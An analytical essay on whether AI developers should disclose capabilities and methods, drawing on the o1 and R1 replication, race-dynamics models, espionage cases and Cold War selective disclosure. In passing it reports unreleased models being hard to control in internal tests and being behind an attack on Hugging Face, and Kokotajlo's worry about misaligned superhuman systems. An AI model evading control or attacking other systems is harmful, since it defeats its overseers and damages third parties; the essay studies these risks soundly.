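In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%.

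OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed rivals that a reasoning model was possible and strongly hinted at how to build one. OpenAI attributed the gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It also reported that accuracy improved steadily with more of this training and with more time to think, which gave rivals reason to shift computing power toward both. OpenAI published sample chains of thought for several problems, but it left out most of the method, including how it calculated the rewards, and gave users only a summary of the model's raw reasoning. Its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning included competitive advantage, user experience and a wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look presentable.

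Rivals caught up with these results within about four months. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME. That month the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported 77.5% for its model in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) and claimed to have matched o1. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes both models, and one from Alibaba's Qwen team, as attempts to replicate o1's performance.

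It would be easy to conclude that OpenAI had given the idea away, but DeepSeek had started on an important part of it earlier. Its researchers published the algorithm behind R1, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and scores each answer against the others:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

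Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for one answer and *A*ᵢ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. R1's training used 16 answers to each question. If 4 are right and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model changes at once.

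DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1. That would have been very fast for a team starting from nothing. Most likely, DeepSeek already had the algorithm and the staff, and learned from o1 that the approach was worth a much larger training run. Outsiders cannot tell how far along DeepSeek was in September, so they cannot say how many months the announcement saved it.

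OpenAI's silence about its method probably did cause its rivals some extra work. Many researchers guessed that o1 searched through branching trees of possible steps, or learned from a second model that graded every step. Moonshot reported that it had needed neither, and the first version of DeepSeek's R1 paper described unsuccessful attempts at both. A much simpler method worked. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that an early version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through training that used no human examples of reasoning and rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format.

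DeepSeek then published its method and the weights. Anyone who had struggled to guess OpenAI's method could now use DeepSeek's, so OpenAI had less to lose by explaining the basic approach in February 2025 than it would have had in September 2024. Withholding a method protects it only until somebody else publishes one that works as well.

The raw reasoning was probably the most useful thing OpenAI withheld, because rivals could have used it for *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. DeepSeek showed that this works well by training several smaller models on R1's outputs. They reasoned better than the ordinary versions of the same models.

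A model's outputs can also reach a rival without anyone trying to copy the model. DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its own model may have learned from them indirectly, but said it had not included them on purpose. Anthropic alleged deliberate copying in February 2026, when it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. If the accusation is right, those companies learned more by using Claude than they could have from any system card.

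### When knowledge helps attackers more than defenders

People who want to misuse a model need different information from companies that want to build one. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for deciding whether publishing potentially dangerous research will increase or reduce misuse.

Under the framework, what attackers gain from publication depends first on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another. It also depends on whether they can use it. They have to notice and understand the research, and they may need money, equipment or skills that it doesn't supply. Attackers gain most if they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Suppose 100 groups would like to attack power grids. If 5 could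 discover a technique themselves and 80 could not use it even with instructions, publication helps the other 15.

The form of a publication affects which groups it helps. A scientific insight is most useful to strong groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps weaker groups that could not have written it, and trained weights help groups that could not afford the training.

Defenders, too, benefit only from information that is new to them and that they can use. The framework also covers how many more people will start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to spread. Publishing a defence can backfire. Grover's developers found that the artificial news articles it wrote were harder to detect once they had got past its detection system, unless the system was trained on many new examples.

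Under this framework, publishing software flaws is relatively easy to justify. Attackers have a good chance of finding a flaw themselves, and the vendor can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Security researchers therefore usually warn the vendor first and publish later. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Publishing nuclear engineering details is even harder to justify, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

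Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the weaknesses AI research exposes are often like flaws in locks, which are harder to fix than flaws in software. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people trusting familiar voices. They tentatively concluded that publication would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. Researchers might still have good reason to publish in those cases, because the analysis leaves out economic growth, public oversight and other benefits.

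A capability result usually contains much less information than a research paper, code or a model. Suppose a developer reports that its model can break into power-grid software in 40 of 100 attempts. That score doesn't reveal any of the flaws the model exploited, so attackers who lack a comparable model can't do much with it, and grid operators have nothing specific to repair. Both mainly learn that such attacks are coming. Who benefits more depends on whether operators can strengthen their systems before attackers get a similar model, which can't be determined from the score alone.

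If Harrow publishes the flaws its model found, the comparison with disclosing software flaws holds almost exactly, and Harrow should warn the vendors first. The comparison also holds fairly well for a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, provided the model runs only on the developer's servers, where the developer can fix it for everyone. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't fix their copies. The comparison fits poorly for a finding that a model can help design a pathogen, because no vendor can release a patch that protects people from the pathogen.

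The December 2026 appeal to adopt post-quantum cryptography was an intermediate case. A defence exists, as it usually does for software, but organisations have to install it across a vast number of systems. It also cannot protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already copied.

Shevlane and Dafoe make one exception to the idea that only added information counts. Researchers sometimes argue that a paper does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They have a point, because if five developers each rely on the other four to publish, all five may publish, and each can truthfully say that its own paper made little difference. But a developer trying to predict the effect of its own paper has to consider what the other four will do. The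 field-wide question is more useful for writing rules that bind all five.

### Spies, insiders and accidents

A developer that decides not to publish still has to keep the secret. The best-known failure to keep one occurred in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence.

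The theft therefore saved perhaps two or three years. On the scale above, Fuchs supplied a method, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. They also had to check what the spies sent them, partly because Beria suspected that some of it might be disinformation. An AI company that already had plenty of chips could use a stolen training method much sooner.

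An insider needs little equipment to steal trade secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers while building ties with technology companies in China. According to prosecutors, he pasted material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The verdict doesn't show how much the theft helped anyone build a better system.

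Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos leaked without espionage, and employees can also reveal secrets out of worry. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described debates over models that the two companies had not released. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and hard, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future models for internal deployment, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

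Rivals could already have inferred much of what the report revealed about capability. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that unreleased models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. When a model breaks into another company's computers, the victim learns something about the model's abilities even if the developer publishes no score. The report added more about intent, because a rival could now consider the possibility that Anthropic or OpenAI would keep its best models to itself, but it revealed almost nothing about method.

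The research institute RAND has described how much protection different secrets would need. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels according to the attackers a system could probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professionals looking for easy targets.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies.
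- SL5 stops those agencies' highest-priority operations.

These levels concern weights, but an idea can be much harder to guard. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each, copying its weights at one megabyte a second would take nearly eight days. That gives a security team some time to notice. The formula for GRPO is short enough to remember, so an engineer can take it to a new job without copying anything.

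### How much would leak anyway?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, made rough guesses about what an adversary would learn for AI 2040, its scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI development together. The group compared three ways of handling algorithmic secrets, the ideas and techniques that improve training.

| Regime | What outsiders can see | Share of algorithmic secrets that leaks |
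|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code and experiments, but not the weights or some of the data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, some of them partly redacted | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Very little, because researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot communicate with anyone outside | About 14% |

On these figures, publishing nearly everything leaks only 20 percentage points more than filtered transparency. Researchers still come and go under filtered transparency, and the group expects them to report most of the algorithms back to their governments. To get the leak down to 14%, a developer would have to stop its researchers from going home, and few companies could hire anyone on those terms. Even total transparency doesn't expose everything, because some progress comes from large datasets that would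 remain private.

The numbers are guesses by people who say they are not security experts and would like to see forecasts from those who are. They also don't measure how quickly secrets would leak. A technique that reaches a rival after three years counts the same as one that reaches it in a week, although the delay could be very valuable. The figures don't describe an ordinary company today either, since all three regimes assume that both governments are watching. They do support the more modest conclusion that publication adds less to an adversary's knowledge when people who know the secret can move freely.

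### Who is left in the dark

Withholding a result keeps it from an adversary if the adversary cannot infer it, test the model, or get it from the developer's staff or files. A new training method that six people at Harrow understand may meet all three conditions for a while. Withholding a public benchmark score for a model already on sale does not keep it secret, because anyone with an account can run the test. Results about unreleased models fall in between, and are easiest to keep secret when the model has done nothing that outsiders can see and few employees know how well it performed.

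How much an adversary learns also depends on who it is. If Harrow's security reaches SL3, it can probably keep a dangerous result from a criminal gang, but it should assume that a major government can obtain the result if it tries hard enough. The gang would then learn a lot from publication, while the government would learn little. Harrow might reasonably withhold the details to keep them from the gang, but not to keep them from the government.

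A foreign government may learn through spying what a developer doesn't publish, but the public has no intelligence service. Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he became president in April 1945, by which time Soviet agents inside the project were already passing its secrets to Moscow. Something similar could happen with the models that Mills describes. If more than two dozen people were willing to discuss them with a reporter, a foreign intelligence service may well have found a source too. Keeping quiet would then give the developer little protection from a foreign government, while customers, shareholders and legislators would lose the chance to object. The developer could still brief regulators in private, but they would first have to know that there was something to ask about.

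## Whether disclosure makes rivals race harder

A published result can change what a rival does even if it teaches the rival no technique. A company that learns it is behind may spend more, cut its safety testing or give up. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Each company's pace therefore depends partly on what it believes about the others.

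Most of the careful thinking about whether disclosure makes rivals race harder comes from formal models. Their results differ because they are based on different assumptions about what rivals learn and how they can respond.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

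A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. Harrow has a capability of 1.6 and its rival has 1.4. If both numbers are public, the rival has nothing to lose by abandoning safety, which would give it a score of 1.4. The highest safety level at which Harrow can still win is then 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the rival's capability were 0.4, Harrow could take every precaution and still win, and the chance of disaster would be zero.

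Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. In equilibrium, where neither team could do better by changing its choice alone, each sets its safety level at half its capability. Harrow chooses 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%, whether its rival is at 1.4 or 0.4. Publication therefore makes this race much more dangerous if the teams are close, and safe if they are far apart.

When enmity, *e*, is lower, a leader can choose more safety with the same lead. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up has to choose a safety level lower by the capability gap, Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so halving the enmity doubles the safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, up to the maximum of 1.

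Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The paper's best-known conclusion is that information makes the race more dangerous. Much of the effect comes from comparing informed teams with teams that don't know even their own capability. In the second row, one of these uninformed teams raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points if it cuts its safety by 0.1. But it also adds a 10% risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it gains nothing by cutting.

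AI developers test their own models, so the useful comparison for them is between the last two columns. In that comparison, publishing everything raises the danger in two rows, makes no difference in one, and lowers it in the row with less enmity. The increase is proportionally largest when µ is 4. Teams that know only their own capability cut corners only if they are weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Once both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are closely matched.

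The model makes a small lead extremely valuable, because the highest score always wins. It also assumes that each team's capability is fixed and that publication reveals every team's capability, so it doesn't describe a single developer that publishes while its rivals stay silent.

### When a small lead may not be enough

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the result. Two states are building a dangerous military technology, and each has a performance *k*, again its capability minus its safety level. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

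P(*i* wins) = e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With *m* at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning. With *m* at 20, the same lead gives 98%. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisiveness strongly affects two states that know they are evenly matched. At maximum enmity, the formula implies that each chooses a safety level of 2/*m*, or complete safety if *m* is 2 or less. At *m* = 10 they choose 0.2 and run an 80% risk of disaster. If they instead know that one is ahead by 1, the risk falls to about 18%, because the leader has room to take precautions.

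Publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if it reveals a wide gap between them, but to cut back on safety to try to win if it reveals that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information about capabilities is less dangerous than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. In this model, decisiveness is high when a new technology builds on an existing one and effort reliably produces progress. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's prediction error before training it, which suggests that frontier AI is at least partly like this. But several companies can sell models of similar quality, so coming second is far from disastrous, which corresponds to low enmity in the model.

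The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's system can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take too few. AI seems to fit this description, since the second-best developer usually releases its model too.

A wide gap between rivals can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, its results show that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Publishing a result that shows a bitter enemy how far behind it is may therefore increase the risk.

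### Seeing a rival slow down

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side makes a single choice about safety. Real companies can watch their rivals for years and respond, so it also matters whether they can tell that a rival has slowed down.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have.

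If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends at a calculable limit. A firm gains from continuing alone only while the proportional increase in its profits exceeds the rate at which disaster strikes. Past that point, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. With one set of the paper's parameters, a monopolist would stop at a technology level of 1.9, while two competing firms would stop by 3.5. The hazard at 3.5 is nearly twice as high as at 1.9, so competition still does harm, but it doesn't make disaster certain.

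Delay can change that. Suppose each firm earns 1 a year and discounts the future at 20% a year. While anyone is advancing, the hazard is 1.05 a year, or about a 65% chance of disaster within twelve months. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 100% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 5%. These figures are invented, but the model's formulas then give the following values:

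| What a firm does | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Races for ever, as its rival does | 3.3 |
| Stops, and its rival notices at once | 5.0 |
| Stops, and its rival takes a month to notice on average | 4.6 |
| Stops, and its rival takes a year to notice on average | 2.6 |

The break-even delay is six months. If rivals take longer than that to notice that a firm has stopped, each firm may reasonably race for ever because it expects the other to, although both would be better off stopping. If they notice sooner, a firm may still be tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

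Trust also matters, since a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh found that both firms race to disaster if trust is low enough. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

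*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. The firms can avoid it by pacing, which here means advancing no faster than safety does.

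Each firm is tempted to cheat because its internal models stay hidden until it deploys them. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and firms deploy models six months after building them, a firm that cheats can run at full speed for six months before its rival sees anything. If the rival has kept to the pace of safety research, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to three months of progress at full speed. The rival can then race too, but it may never catch up.

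Whether the firms can sustain pacing despite this temptation depends on the level of risk. If the risk is low, they can't, however open they are. If it is high, they can, however long the lag, because cheating would endanger the cheater's own profits. In between, they can only if the lag is short enough.

In the model, a firm with capability *A*ᵢ whose rival has *A*ⱼ earns e^(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ). With α = 2, β = 1.5, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 0.6, and a constant hazard of 0.5 whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing is worth 2.9 to a firm. Cheating is worth 2.3 if the lag is six months and 3.0 if it is a year, so a firm does better by pacing only if the lag is below a threshold of about eleven months.

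Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest having an outside evaluator, such as METR, work inside the company. The rival needs reliable information about the developer's pace, but that information need not be public. The argument assumes that the evaluator's reports are true and that firms believe the risk is high enough to be worth avoiding. The firms in the model care only about their own lost profits, so companies that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to cooperate.

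These results are compatible with the earlier warning about publishing capabilities, because firms learn different things in the two models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that learns its rival is close can respond only once, by cutting safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm learns whether its rival is keeping to a limit, and can change its own speed in response. A single benchmark score mainly shows how close a rival is. A regular series of internal scores also shows whether the rival is keeping to a limit, so it could help sustain an agreement between firms that want one, or alarm firms that have none.

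### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race and that somebody who cut corners on safety would win it. He explained why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He used "AGI" to mean a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task.

He now thought that rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless of what anyone announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out through spying, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. On this view, secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed.

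Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after it existed. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, for fear of competitors, a public backlash or a government shutdown, while they used it to build something more powerful. A few dozen people would then have to check whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought this group would most likely end up with superhuman systems that it wrongly believed were aligned with its intentions. If the systems were aligned, the group would hold unprecedented power.

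Kokotajlo proposed that companies promise not to train AGI in secret and accept reporting rules that would make secret training hard. For example, once a company's models reached certain scores, it would keep a public leaderboard of its best internal results. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it used internally. It would also publish its argument that the models were safe and let employees criticise it in public without approval. The weights would stay secret. Kokotajlo estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety arguments and the search for misalignment, though he said he wasn't confident about his policy recommendations.

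The claim that rivals are already racing as hard as they can is the weakest part of the argument, because it covers only speed. *Racing to the Precipice* models teams that compete by giving up safety. A company that has hired everyone it can and bought every available chip can still shorten its testing when a rival publishes an alarming result.

The claim that developers are already moving at full speed is also out of date. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, so at least one leading developer could have gone faster. If such pacing becomes common, developers will have more room to accelerate in response to an alarming result. They will also need to see more of each other's internal progress to sustain the pacing. The case for openness would then rest less on Kokotajlo's assumption and more on Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning.

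### The objection from other American companies

A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* suggested that American companies and the developers of open models might learn a great deal from Kokotajlo's measures, since American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The commenter said the measures could speed these rivals up by pointing to the right research direction, helping them justify and raise very large investments, and making distillation possible.

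Only one of these requires technical information to leave the company. A rival's executive can cite a developer's internal score when asking investors for another ten billion dollars without knowing how the developer achieved it, so withholding the method does not prevent this.

One respondent agreed that these were good reasons for a company not to publish on its own, but asked what would happen if every company had to. The answer would then depend on whether American companies spend more on safety when their domestic rivals are further behind, and on how that effect compares with the benefit of involving more people. The respondent also suggested that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening. Everyone else lacks a credible source and can dismiss the rumours as hype.

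These points weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. If investors already know, publication does little to help a rival raise money. But a general impression that a competitor is doing well is less useful than its exact scores, and much less useful than access to its model. A rule that applied to every company would also disadvantage the leader most, because it has the most to reveal.

Ideally, a transparency rule would move information from reckless companies to careful ones. But companies that spend heavily on security may also spend the most on safety. If so, the careful companies have kept the most secrets and would lose the most from the rule.

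In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader whose advantage is known to be 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6 when enmity is at its maximum, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader's disclosures help the runner-up cut the gap to 0.2, the chance rises to 80%. This harm adds to the effect of knowing who is ahead, because the runner-up has become more capable. In the original model, publication reveals the teams' capabilities but never changes them.

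Another commenter raised the possibility that sharing might slow the whole field, since companies that can't keep algorithmic secrets have less reason to invest in finding them, but thought this too speculative to rely on. The commenter also put the chance that public pressure would make safety spending worse at 2% to 20%, for instance because companies might concentrate on public relations or legal problems. The commenter found none of these points especially strong and was sympathetic to the idea that more transparency would probably increase spending on safety.

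The participants came closer to agreement on misuse. The person who raised the original objection had noted that laboratories don't share models that lack refusal training, even with academics. The person who replied proposed monitoring the outside researchers and doubted that ten thousand of them could do much harm through an interface, except perhaps in biology. Someone else suggested limiting how much text each researcher could generate and having people audit about 0.1% of the transcripts. Such limits would also make distillation harder, because copying a model takes many of its answers.

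Another reader wondered whether there was much to keep secret. The remaining problems were already well known, including memory, hallucinations and the length of tasks that models could handle. This reader would guess that a company three to nine months ahead was ahead on those problems. Such a guess would give a rival a rough direction, but not the company's score or method.

### Races in a simulated world

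Some evidence about how people respond to a rival's progress comes from games. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, two representing governments and two technology companies. In each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects on a branching tree of technologies. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, and the game builds towards AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

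The facilitators reported that when all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They recruited each other's staff and chose projects that would increase their research capacity. Public research could also let several teams reach the most advanced AI in the same turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind learned of the leader's progress from published research or by hacking, then attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

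Secrecy didn't calm the rivalry either. Teams that hid their research tried to steal one another's, and success often depended on who was better at hacking. Companies talked to governments a lot about safety but often neglected it themselves. Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, someone usually broke the agreement. The facilitators also noticed that teams might keep safety research private because publishing it could reveal something about their capabilities, so rivals could finish the game without precautions that another team had already worked out.

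In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety, and no team took it. Real companies have sometimes been more careful with less powerful systems, as Anthropic was when it withheld Mythos Preview from public release.

The study cannot show that openness caused the races. The companies in the game generally ended up racing anyway, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how often they did so when research was secret. Players also had victory conditions to meet, so slowing down could make them lose. Finally, publishing a breakthrough in the game gave other teams research to build on, much more than a real system card provides.

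The evidence is also limited because it consists mostly of the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most sessions included people who worked in AI or were training to, which probably made the play more realistic, but the organisers found many of the groups by word of mouth. The games are useful for showing how a disclosure might lead to theft or attack, but much less useful for estimating how often it would.

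### When real rivals reacted

Google's "green lane" after ChatGPT is a documented case of a developer changing its plans because of a rival. It looks very much like Google gave up some precaution for speed. But Google was responding to a product anyone could use, and a system card with the same information might have had much less effect.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 is a closer example of a published result, but DeepSeek had a head start, so it is difficult to say how far the announcement changed DeepSeek's plans. Nvidia's shares fell after R1, which shows that investors changed their minds but not that any American developer changed its budget.

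None of these cases isolates the effect of a published score. Companies rarely explain how they would have spent their money if a competitor had published nothing. Their accounts may also be unreliable, because executives who want more investment or lighter regulation have a reason to say a rival's latest result makes those changes urgent.

The Manhattan Project shows how a lack of information can drive a race. American scientists feared a German bomb and could not tell how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. Accurate information about German weakness might have stopped him from warning President Roosevelt in 1939 that a bomb was possible. Such information had much less effect once the programme was under way. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the Americans still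 tested their first bomb that July.

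## Choosing which capabilities to reveal

American leaders in the Cold War had to decide how much the Soviet Union should know about their weapons. Hiding a new weapon could lead Soviet leaders to overestimate their chances of winning a war, but revealing it could let Soviet engineers start work on a way to defeat it. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it practises *selective disclosure*, which means publishing some true results and withholding others to influence readers.

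### Secrets that stop working once the enemy knows

A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a technique for disabling the enemy's missiles through a software flaw may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls the second kind of weapon a clandestine capability. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The machine can't deter an attack because the Soviet Union keeps it secret.

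Deterrence depends on military strength, which is hard to judge before a war (Montgomery, 2019). A government could announce that it can disable an enemy's missiles without explaining how, but the enemy would have little reason to believe it, so states sometimes stage demonstrations instead.

Green and Long (2020) argued in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state in a long peacetime competition can gain by revealing some of its clandestine capabilities, whereas scholars had mostly assumed that states would keep them secret. Revealing a capability is less risky if the state has, or could develop, another way to do the same job. The state is also more willing to reveal a capability if it doubts that its rival can respond with a countermeasure.

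Two cases from the 1980s show the extremes. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. The programme was hard to replace and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the Americans kept it secret. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had many other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

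An invented example shows how the two considerations combine. Suppose a secret technique is worth 10 units a year to a state and would stay secret for another five years if not revealed. If the state reveals it, the state loses the technique's value from when the enemy fixes the weakness until the five years end. A substitute that does 80% of the job and still works after the fix reduces that loss by 80%.

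| Cost of revealing the technique | Enemy needs four years to fix the weakness | Enemy needs one month |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 10 | 49 |
| Substitute does 80% of the job | 2 | 10 |

A political gain worth 5 would justify revealing the technique only in the bottom-left case, while a gain worth 20 would justify it in every case but the top-right. The other two cases are close calls, which Austin Long described as "a little more mixed" in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), International Security's podcast about the article.

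The article's main case is the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the US Navy could track these submarines. This gave the United States a warning of Soviet plans for a major war that it could hardly get any other way. The United States also expected the Soviets to fix the weakness quickly if they found out, so it kept the capability secret. Then John Walker's spy ring in the Navy told the Soviets, who built missiles with a much longer range and moved the submarines closer to home, where Soviet forces could protect them.

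By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to find Soviet submarines and was confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter ones, whatever they learned. Admirals began to discuss the capability openly, including before Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that American military and industrial power was too great to match.

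Austin Long judged this late disclosure fairly effective, but the evidence for its effect on Soviet decisions is less clear than that for American motives. Even the earlier Soviet withdrawal had more than one cause. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that longer-range missiles also let the Soviet navy follow its long-standing preference for defence.

Holmes also objects to treating the choice as all or nothing. A navy can reveal that it can hit a ship from a certain distance and still hide the technical details of the missile. He adds that extreme secrecy can weaken a weapon, because the people who will use it never get to practise under realistic conditions.

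### When the rival copies the weapon

A rival that learns about a weapon may build its own instead of looking for a countermeasure. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison and Herzog, 2020) raises this danger in response to Green and Long. The Soviet Union did something similar with the B-1 bomber, which the United States had developed in public. According to *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), the B-1 influenced the development of the Soviet Tu-160, which looks rather like it.

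Revealing a capability can be a mistake even if the rival has no countermeasure, because the rival may copy it. Suppose a state reveals an aircraft that its rival won't be able to detect for ten years. If the rival can build a similar aircraft in five, the state will have to defend against it, and other countries may build their own.

The risk may depend on what the state reveals, an answer that fits Green and Long's framework. When the admirals told Congress they could find Soviet submarines, they didn't explain how to build the equipment. This answer is less reassuring in AI, where just learning that something is possible can help a rival, as the announcement of o1 probably did.

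### Stealth aircraft

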